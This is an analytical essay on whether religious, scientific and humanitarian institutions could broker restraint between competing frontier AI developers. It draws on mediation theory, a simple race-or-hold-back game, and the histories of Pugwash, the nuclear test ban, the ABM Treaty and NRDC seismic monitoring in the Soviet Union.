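# Could religious, scientific and humanitarian institutions broker restraint between competing AI developers?

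## What a broker can change between competitors

A broker is a third party that helps rivals reach an agreement or keep one. Governments in conflict have long turned to brokers, and some of the best known, such as popes, the Red Cross and groups of scientists, had no army and little money. They can be called "moral institutions" because their influence comes mainly from their ethical, scientific or humanitarian standing. Their services to rival states have ranged from carrying letters to checking whether a government was keeping its word.

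In September 2026 it became a practical question whether they could do the same for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories came out for a slower pace within nine hours. Within days, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported splits over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

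It is easier for a developer to favour a slower pace for everybody than to slow down first. A developer that holds back while others press on may lose customers, staff and its lead, and the danger that worried it remains because somebody else builds the system anyway. Developers therefore tend to make restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or forgo something they could do, conditional on their rivals doing the same. A broker is useful to the extent that it makes this condition easier to meet, by changing either what rivals believe about each other or the consequences of cheating.

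### How far these institutions stand apart from states

The term "non-governmental" fits some of these institutions better than others. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is sovereign in international law. It signs treaties, exchanges ambassadors, and is legally distinct from Vatican City, the small territory it governs. Reichberg, Nathan and Alford (2025) write in *Religious and secular mediators need each other* that well over 150 states have a papal ambassador, or nuncio, and that these diplomats have unparalleled access to government elites. An AI company that talks to the Holy See is dealing with something close to a foreign government, but one with no AI industry to protect.

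The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private association under Swiss law, and its governing members are all Swiss. Unlike an ordinary charity, it has specific tasks, such as visiting prisoners, under the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the conduct of war. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, note that the committee disclaims any general role as a mediator but has become the main intermediary on humanitarian questions in war. Its mandate does not cover commercial competition, so it would approach AI developers with its reputation and experience but without the treaty that gives it access elsewhere.

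Scientific academies vary most in their independence from government. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private body chartered by Congress, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. When their members meet, they may have very different freedom to speak for themselves. But a state academy's agreement may carry official weight that a private academy's cannot.

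Private dialogue and mediation groups depend largely on money from official donors, which makes independence a delicate subject for them. Stroup (2026), in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators*, read the public documents of thirty-five such groups and found that thirty-one heavily emphasised their expertise, while only seven did the same for their independence. A body that brokered between AI companies while taking their money would have the same difficulty.

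### The tasks, from carrying messages to guaranteeing a deal

A broker may provide one service or several, and *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) usefully suggests separating the services from whoever performs them. Six services matter here, listed from least to most demanding.

- Good offices: the broker opens contact, carries messages or provides a place to meet. It needs discretion and the trust of both sides. Zartman and Touval liken a mediator in this role to a telephone wire.
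- Convening: the broker brings people together for discussion, whether or not any rivals are negotiating. Track-two dialogues, unofficial talks between people from rival countries who do not negotiate for their governments, belong here. The convener needs enough standing that the right people turn up.
- Mediation: the broker takes part in the talks and may propose terms, which the parties can refuse. An arbitrator, by contrast, issues a verdict that the parties have promised in advance to accept. A mediator has to know the subject and what each side could live with.
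- Drafting a shared standard: the broker writes a text that each rival can adopt, for example a definition of the training runs that a moratorium (an agreed temporary stop to a defined activity) would cover. This takes technical competence of a high order.
- Verification: the broker checks by agreed means whether each party is keeping its commitment. It needs access to sites, records or computers, and staff who understand what they find there.
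- Guaranteeing: the broker stands behind the deal, rewarding those who keep it or penalising those who break it. For that it needs resources or power over the parties.

Publicly appealing for restraint is different from brokering it. Reichberg and colleagues recount that Pope Leo made a similar distinction when an interviewer asked about the war in Ukraine. He separated the Holy See's voice in favour of peace from a role as mediator, which he thought less realistic.

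Scholars often use "mediation" for nearly everything a third party might do. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) divides it into three kinds. In information mediation, the third party only passes on information; in procedural mediation, it controls the agenda or the proposals; and in directive mediation, it enforces agreements or uses rewards and threats. Information mediation is the most common, presumably because few third parties have the means for anything stronger. According to Stroup, private organisations rarely lead high-level peace talks, and instead host dialogue, design the process and build relationships.

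### Whether weakness is a handicap

Political scientists have argued for decades over how much a mediator without power can achieve. Zartman and Touval conclude from eight case studies that parties accept a mediator for the outcome it can deliver, and care much less whether it is neutral. The United States accepted Algeria as its go-between with Iran in the hostage crisis of 1979–81 because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 although Moscow was closer to India. They argue that a mediator needs leverage, which comes from the parties' own need for a way out, the mediator's ability to shift its support towards one side, and side payments it can offer or withhold.

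A moral institution can offer competing developers almost no compensation, and it can do little to favor one over another beyond praise and blame. Its leverage must therefore come mainly from the developers' own need for a way out. Zartman and Touval rank such need as the chief source of leverage in their cases, and add that a mediator can sharpen a sense of need but cannot create it. If they are right, how badly the developers want a way out matters more than who offers to help them find it. They also write that the ICRC manages with limited leverage because the humanitarian issues it handles seldom affect governments' vital interests. That is less encouraging here, because the speed at which a frontier developer trains its next model is about as vital an interest as the company has.

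By contrast, Princen (1992) argues in *Intermediaries in International Conflict* that mediators with bargaining power are not always the most effective. Some mediators, because they lack power, can affect the norms by which disputants deal with each other, which powerful mediators cannot do. This is plausible, because a party can confide in somebody who has no means of exploiting the confidence, and can accept their suggestion without seeming to give in to pressure. *The Rise of NGO Mediators in Contemporary Peacemaking* draws on Princen to list what the Vatican has in place of military resources: moral legitimacy, confidentiality, an international audience and an information network. Stroup also finds that mediators with fewer resources can look less threatening.

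Evidence from past wars complicates both positions. Mediators who use heavy-handed leverage tend to secure a short-term deal but make lasting peace less likely, according to work by the political scientist Kyle Beardsley that Social Science Space summarised in *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012). Beardsley found the best prospects where a single third party mediates between opponents who can wait for a self-enforcing arrangement. That finding favours a patient broker without coercive power. But in *Intervention without leverage*, which uses data on conflicts within states, Beardsley also found that weak mediators are more likely to appear when one party has strong reasons to stall, such as a shifting balance of bargaining power. The balance between AI developers shifts with every major release, and a company could use talks led by a powerless mediator to appear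 cooperative while it continued training.

Fey and Ramsay prove that in a broad class of bargaining games, a mediator who knows only what the parties choose to disclose can achieve no more than they could by talking directly, because a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff the mediator. Consistent with this, their reanalysis of disputes between 1937 and 1985 found that mediators who only passed on information, with no source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

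*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a much more favourable result from different assumptions. In its model, each side is secretly strong or weak, and the mediator hears from both in private. The mediator sometimes recommends an equal split even when one side is weak, so that a strong party never learns for certain that it could have demanded more. When run properly, this scheme prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with full enforcement powers would. However, the mediator must be willing to quit in some cases where both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise a weak side would have no reason to admit weakness.

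Hörner and colleagues trace their disagreement with Fey and Ramsay to what the parties are hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a party hides its own costs of fighting, which matter to the opponent only because they help predict how that party will behave. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a party hides its strength, which directly affects what both sides would get from a fight. AI developers have both kinds of secret. An unreleased model far ahead of the competition resembles hidden strength, and a confidential broker might help in that case. A chief executive's private willingness to lose a year of revenue is more like a hidden cost. An institution whose mission is never to give up on a settlement may also find it hard to walk out of talks.

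### A worked example

A simple game shows which of the six tasks could matter, and when. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3, and let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds 2/3. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will hold back. At *p* = 0.6, racing is worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4, so a cautious developer races. At *p* = 0.7, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. A broker who only builds confidence, by carrying messages or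 hosting meetings, can therefore change a developer's decision.

Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5. A developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so no level of confidence in the rival justifies restraint, and a broker who builds trust only exposes developers to a loss. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the earlier version, where racing alone is worth 3, an assurance game.

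In practice neither developer knows which figure its rival has in mind. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) models that situation. Each player knows its own temptation to cheat but not the other's, about which a mediator has some independent evidence. What the mediator says can change *p* if the players believe it. Kydd's central result is that, in a single encounter, they have no reason to believe a mediator that cares only about getting cooperation, because it will vouch for both sides whatever it knows. To be credible, the mediator must prefer no cooperation to an outcome in which one side exploits the other.

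If a moral institution that has campaigned for slower AI would welcome one company slowing down alone, that company has reason to discount the institution's assurances about its competitors. Reputation can partly solve this problem. In the repeated version of Kydd's model, a mediator that vouches for a cheat never works again, and fear of this can keep even a somewhat biased mediator honest. An old institution has a good deal of reputation to lose. Bias can also help a mediator deliver a different kind of message. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) found that when a mediator warns one side that its opponent will not back down, that side believes the warning only if the mediator is biased in its favour.

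Verification and penalties can make restraint worthwhile when confidence in a rival is not enough. In the earlier case, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, suppose a developer that races while its rival holds back has a 50 percent chance of being caught and loses 4 if it is. The expected loss of 2 reduces the payoff to 3 and restores the assurance game, in which a developer needs 67 percent confidence that its rival will hold back. If the chance of detection is only 25 percent, racing alone is worth 4 and the developer needs complete certainty. At 75 percent, it needs only 50 percent confidence. False alarms raise the confidence required. If inspectors with a 50 percent detection rate also have a 10 percent chance of wrongly accusing a developer that holds back, with the same loss of 4, the threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent.

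In this game, detecting a violation changes nothing unless the violator also suffers a loss. Someone has to impose the loss of 4, which equals everything a developer gains from holding back together with its rival. Zartman and Touval write that the ICRC can confer or withhold a sort of seal of approval, which governments value on humanitarian matters. Censure from a church or an academy would hardly cause an AI company a loss that large by itself. It could if regulators, customers or investors acted on the finding, with the moral institution verifying restraint and those groups guaranteeing it.

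The task gets harder as the number of developers grows. If five developers each comply with an independent probability of 0.9, all five comply only 59 percent of the time. For any one developer, the chance that the other four all comply is just under 66 percent. If a single defector is enough to spoil the bargain, that is slightly below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, even though each rival is quite reliable.

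### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is time, because the two developers choose only once, while real ones face the same choice with each new model. Suppose they play repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and one act of cheating ends restraint for good. Even with a temptation of 5, holding back is then the better choice as long as a developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. A broker that can only detect and report cheating becomes valuable in that setting, because the rivals punish it themselves. This argument fails if one round of racing could produce a lead that nobody ever closes, and some people at frontier companies believe that AI systems that help build their successors could produce such a lead.

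The developers in the example are also identical. In practice, a developer that is behind may gain from a pause that lets it catch up, and the leader may refuse for the same reason. One company's compliance is also unlikely to be independent of another's, since companies watch one another and one defection could set off the rest. The table omits governments, which can forbid an agreement, impose one, or push a national champion to race. Its payoffs cover only the companies, so the 4 for mutual restraint doesn't measure whether the public is better off.

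Finally, "hold back" is a single recognisable act in the table, but a real developer could stop a training run and carry on with research that makes the next run cheaper, and its rivals would disagree about whether it had kept its word. Until someone defines holding back in writing, no one can estimate *p* or detect a breach. Even a good text settles less than it appears to. *Conceits and Callings* (2006), a paper from the HD Centre, an organisation of professional mediators, criticises how much public attention goes to drafting peace agreements and how little goes to carrying them out, which takes years.

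## Pugwash and nuclear arms control, 1955–1972

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957, are probably the best-known attempt by scientists to encourage restraint between hostile governments. Senior scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs met to discuss nuclear weapons while both sides were building more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963 and another limiting missile defences in 1972. Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve for either treaty.

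### From a manifesto to a conference

On 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* to reporters in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nine others also signed. The manifesto warned about nuclear war and urged scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. Russell, a firm anti-communist, had worked on the text with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist who led the pro-Soviet World Peace Council, but no Soviet scientist signed it.

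The conference took two years to arrange. A Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting in London in August 1955, but organisational and political difficulties delayed the full conference, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the meeting and provided the house. The Manifesto had been a public appeal, but the work that grew out of it was bringing people together, which required different skills and much less publicity.

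### How the meetings worked

*Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the Pugwash conferences as informal but carefully managed. A small Continuing Committee, initially of American, British and Soviet scientists, chose the venue, the programme and the guests, often on personal recommendation. Participants circulated papers in advance and spoke as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in the words of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation for many years. They could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged evening dinners and concerts. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

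Participants spoke as individuals, but the Soviet state chose its participants for their political reliability and questioned them when they came home. Western participants were freer to criticise their governments but often had less access to them, and relied on better-connected colleagues such as Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. The Soviet participants' closeness to the state had an advantage, because an American who persuaded a senior Soviet academician had reached someone with direct access to the Soviet leadership, even if the academician could not admit in the meeting to being persuaded.

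Soviet attendance also depended on support from the country's leader. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Soviet archives, writes in the Kraft and Sachse volume that the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred openly pro-communist peace organisations to Pugwash. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, overruled the ministry after the physicist Leo Szilard made the case for Pugwash to him.

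Private funding kept the conferences separate from governments but caused other problems. Eaton was a friend of Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, so the American group decided to stop taking his money. It then approached about thirty foundations in 1963, and most refused. The historian Paul Rubinson, whose chapter in Kraft and Sachse draws on the group's papers, reports that it needed an estimated $50,000 a year and usually operated on about half that. The Ford Foundation apparently asked for more "reliable" leaders before it would pay for a 1961 conference, but eventually paid without getting them. A convener that turns down a compromised donor may therefore face conditions from the next one.

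### The test ban and the number of inspections

Nine of the first eleven conferences discussed a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the discussion was about how to detect cheating. After the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to sponsor a conference of experts on the same problem in Geneva that summer. According to the National Security Archive, the experts examined air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. Underground explosions were the hardest to identify, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the Geneva findings, mentions perhaps as many as 100 regional inspections a year, even if they covered only events of five kilotons or more.

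The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors, and the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested twenty. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961 and walked out of the Geneva talks two months later, after 353 meetings.

In 1962 scientists in the Pugwash network proposed reducing the need for on-site inspections by placing sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", in earthquake zones. The stations would record tremors without foreign staff. According to a March 1963 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, an international body or the other side would have some form of supervision over the equipment and data collection, so that the host country could not secretly alter the data. The Soviet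 government took up the idea, but Washington was more cautious and wanted the boxes to supplement inspections and its own detection network.

American policy was also shifting. Wiesner reportedly favoured giving up permanent monitoring posts on Soviet soil and relying instead on distant instruments and international inspections of suspicious events. Time reported that he drew some support from an underground French test in the Sahara, which American instruments had detected from more than 5,000 miles away.

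As both sides made concessions, the dispute narrowed to the number of inspections, and informal contact did some harm here. American and Soviet scientists had privately discussed what number might be acceptable, and Soviet leaders came to believe that a very low one would do. Official conversations added to the confusion. In a letter to Khrushchev held by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy wrote that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding". Khrushchev had the impression that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that Washington might accept between two and four inspections a year, but Kennedy wrote that Dean remembered a different number.

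In January 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten, or by some accounts ten to twelve, and came down to seven within weeks. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that March that the Soviet side would not go above three. The Americans treated three as a first offer, but Khrushchev thought he had already made the agreed concession, so their request for more probably looked to him like bad faith.

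Unofficial talks carry this risk because no government has authorised them, which is also what lets a scientist explore a compromise. When the scientist also advises a president, a guess about where the bargaining might end can sound like an offer, and it sounds firmer each time someone repeats it. A broker can reduce the risk by recording who authorised each message and confirming any figure with its source. This was difficult at Pugwash because the talks were confidential and participants wrote little down.

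Under simple assumptions, improving the instruments would have helped more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven, which suggests that the scientists were working on the more important part of the problem. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would include at least one of the tests about 14 percent of the time, and seven would do so about 31 percent of the time. If better instruments explained all but 20 of the tremors, leaving the five tests among them, three inspections would include at least one test 60 percent of the time. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they might also visit the right place and find nothing.

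The governments never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests. Brac (1984), in *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, attributes this omission to the failure to agree on inspections, and adds that factions opposed to any compromise constrained both leaders. Non-governmental scientists did not start seismic monitoring of Soviet tests until 1986.

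Pugwash's contribution was therefore mixed. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me" in working for a test ban. But the treaty succeeded by avoiding the question Pugwash had given the most attention. In the Senate debate, opponents accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators that the treaty did not rest on trust.

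### Missile defence

The second episode concerned anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. The scientists objected to deploying them, a position many people find counterintuitive because ABMs are defensive. They argued that if one superpower deployed interceptors, its rival would fear that its own missiles no longer deterred an attack, and would add more missiles and decoys to get through. Both would then have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

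American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues in papers and conversations from 1964 onwards. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that they argued ABM systems would fail against a determined opponent and set off a race between offence and defence, and that they proposed a treaty to limit them. Lev Artsimovich, who directed the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took part in these exchanges and, according to von Hippel, later helped persuade their government.

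Some of this work took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller offshoot of Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist and Pugwash regular, chaired the American side. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalls going to Moscow with the group, which sometimes met in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy. A small bilateral group could return to a technical argument with the same people, which was hard at a conference with delegates from dozens of countries.

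Soviet leaders at first rejected limits on missile defence. When President Johnson pressed for them in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, replied in effect that defensive weapons save lives and that offensive weapons were the problem. The Soviet position changed within a few years, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

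The treaty lasted for thirty years. When the United States withdrew, Pugwash (2002) published an analysis that attributed the decision partly to American domestic politics, where a small but well-placed group of missile-defence supporters in Congress had campaigned against the treaty during the 1990s. Russia, China and many American allies objected without effect. Whatever influence the scientists had on the leaders who signed the treaty, they had no means of making later leaders keep it.

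### The charge that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda

Many American officials thought the conferences helped Moscow more than they helped peace. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the meetings as tools of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. Rubinson finds that the report relied on friendly coverage of Pugwash in left-wing newspapers and had little immediate effect.

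A more serious complaint came in 1964, after a conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. The Continuing Committee announced that one of its working groups unanimously opposed an American plan for a multilateral nuclear force within NATO. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, wrote to Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, that the conference had one-sidedly endorsed Soviet policies. He doubted "the usefulness of the entire exercise".

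Feld answered that Thompson saw Pugwash almost entirely as part of a propaganda duel. Occasional small Soviet advantages, he wrote, were "a small price to pay" for serious discussion with some of Eastern Europe's most influential scientists. Rubinson thinks the reply was reasonable but could not have persuaded officials who counted every Soviet gain as an American loss. Alvin Weinberg, another prominent physicist, argued to Feld that Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not adopted, and warned that it could not do this if the department stopped listening.

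Research in Soviet-bloc archives supports part of the charge. Moscow saw Pugwash as useful for its diplomacy, and Soviet scientists had to repeat enough of the official line to keep the Communist Party's support. But Western governments also tried to use the meetings. Kraft and Sachse's volume includes evidence that the British Foreign Office asked in 1963 whether the Americans intended to plant official views at that year's conference. By 1965 it had learned that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants but sent no official representative, which made the results easier to disown.

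The criticism applies best to the public statements. Soviet delegates could take a favourable communiqué home as proof that the trip was worthwhile, and each one damaged the Americans' credibility in Washington. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller advised the American leaders to keep polemics in the plenary sessions and protect the working groups, where he thought the productive exchanges happened. A private channel has little need for a communiqué, although Soviet participants may have needed one to be allowed to attend again.

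### Whether the contacts caused the treaties

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics", wording that does not credit them with any particular treaty. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that the work of such groups mattered to the Soviet side, although many observers considered their influence negligible, and that Pugwash participants significantly influenced Soviet policy on missile defence.

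The clearest records are of what scientists told the American government. After the second conference, in 1958, Wiesner reported to President Eisenhower and the President's Science Advisory Committee that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviet side was willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. Feld regularly sent the department conference papers and statements. None of this shows that the reports changed a decision, and in March 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told a visiting Pugwash organiser that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences".

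Evidence from the Soviet side is thinner. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy, records that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Evangelista did find a draft memorandum from September 1972 among Millionshchikov's papers, in which Soviet participants assessed fifteen years of Pugwash for the leadership of the Academy. Participants seeking permission to continue had an obvious reason to report that Pugwash worked.

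Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers* describes a letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists credited their American counterparts with much of the change of mind among leading Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The Americans had persuaded them that simple countermeasures could defeat missile defences and that building such defences would only feed the arms race. The letter is useful evidence of this change because it comes from the Soviet side. But the committee wrote it more than a decade later, when it was seeking American help against a new round of missile defence. The letter also concerned the views of physicists, while a treaty needed the Politburo's approval.

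Historians who doubt the strong claim point to interests that governments already had. Kraft and Sachse note that Western capitals began sending advisers to the conferences in the early 1960s, once they saw a benefit to themselves. They find influence so hard to trace in this secretive setting that they prefer to study Pugwash as a place where science met politics. Rubinson shows that the American group's access depended heavily on who was president. It peaked around the 1963 treaty and fell under Johnson, who feared attacks from anti-communists and disliked scientists' advice on national security.

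The ABM Treaty has other possible explanations. Missile defences were expensive and might not work, so each government had reason to forgo them if its rival did the same. Satellites could photograph large radars and launch sites, so this treaty, unlike a full test ban, needed no foreign inspectors. American officials had also adopted the scientists' reasoning as their negotiating position and could press it on Moscow in official talks.

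*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests Evangelista's account and weighs these possibilities most explicitly. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' concerns were important in persuading Soviet leaders to accept limits and that the leaders would have accepted them anyway. Rani also thinks the scientists could succeed only because leaders already had other strong reasons to favour a limit. One reader objected that this is hard to reconcile with the study's description of Pugwash as a big win. Another, a doctoral researcher on arms control, pointed out that the treaty also needed formal negotiations and a secret channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Rani replied that the conferences were probably not essential to the treaty, but had helped to make Moscow enthusiastic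 about extensive limits.

That more modest claim fits the evidence best. It is well established that American scientists explained the case against missile defence to influential Soviet colleagues, and there is good testimony that they convinced some of them. It is plausible but unproven that those colleagues changed the Soviet government's decision. Johnson's coolness towards Pugwash does not count heavily against the claim, because on missile defence the scientists needed to persuade the Soviet government, and their Soviet contacts still had access to it. The claim is weaker for the 1963 treaty, since the final text dropped the inspections that the scientists had tried to make acceptable.

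Pugwash is famous partly because treaties followed it, so neither treaty shows how such meetings usually turn out. A fair estimate would have to include the dialogues that achieved nothing. Pugwash also began when, as Rani notes, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy. A new channel is most useful when rivals have no other, but researchers at competing AI companies in California already meet regularly.

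## Non-governmental seismic monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests, 1986–1988

The 1963 treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for them. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), tried to settle that dispute by experiment. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with matching stations around the American site in Nevada. Neither government signed the agreement. The stations resembled the sealed ones that Pugwash scientists had proposed in 1962, except that people would run the instruments.

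### A moratorium that Washington said nobody could check

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the halt several times and offered to make it permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda and said nobody could verify it.

The administration's case drew on an older dispute. A 1974 treaty, which both countries observed although the US Senate had not ratified it, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1981 American officials repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the accusations largely to geology. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan carries them well, so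 an explosion of the same size looks larger in Kazakhstan. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the formula based on Nevada gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested.

Officials also emphasized random error. Analysts could estimate a yield to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test that appeared to be at the limit might be twice as large. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a 1-in-40 chance of registering at 150 or less, and the same chance of registering above 600. A government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

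Stations inside the Soviet Union could also reduce the error by letting analysts combine several kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, together they are accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Paine worked for the NRDC and was not neutral, but in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also found that well-calibrated seismic methods were about as good as the on-site technique the administration preferred.

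### How the agreement came about

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, first thought of placing seismometers around only the Nevada test site, to expose secret American tests. He realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour Moscow, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986 asking for permission. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also urge Reagan to join the moratorium. That would have turned a technical proposal into a partisan one, so Cochran dropped the letters.

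Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev, had a similar idea. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985 he proposed a non-governmental laboratory for detecting nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recount in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. Von Hippel, who was in the audience, offered to look for Western partners. He and Velikhov then organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, where Cochran presented his plan. On 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired the NRDC's board.

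DeWind and Cochran had briefed the State Department before they left for Moscow. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, replied with a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the project, and they took this as permission. Back in New York, three foundations each gave them half a million dollars. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, many times what the American Pugwash group had needed for its meetings.

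### What the stations could detect

American seismologists set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July 1986. Stations at Bayanaul and Karasu followed, completing a triangle around the test site. Cochran remembers Karkaralinsk as about 180 km from the site. *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian-language history, gives 200 to 300 km for the whole network.

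The first instruments were portable and sat on the surface. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent stations that replaced them. Workers drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite to keep the seismometers away from surface noise. A computer would sample the seismometers' output 250 times a second. Fast sampling mattered because explosions produce stronger high-frequency waves than earthquakes do. Amramina and Pilipenko describe a recorder that began to move two minutes before a scheduled explosion. Many present thought the blast had gone off early, but a seismologist from San Diego saw at once that it was a distant earthquake.

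In November 1986, before the borehole instruments were installed, the NRDC predicted that they would detect explosions of "a few tons". The partners tested the network in the first week of September 1987. According to Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (1989), fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions. *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* (Given, Tarasov and colleagues, 1990) reports that the charges were 10, 20 and 10 tonnes and analyses recordings made 156 to 637 km away. The clearest signals were 400 times as strong as the background noise. Amramina and Pilipenko put the network's detection threshold at about 10 tonnes, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit.

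Such sensitivity mattered because a country could try to hide a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavern, which would muffle the seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban had claimed that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. A 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity weakened it by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies, and by less at high ones. If signal strength is roughly proportional to yield, a 60-fold reduction would make a one-kiloton test look like a 17-tonne explosion, which the network could detect. A 300-fold reduction would make it look like an explosion of about 3 tonnes, which might go undetected.

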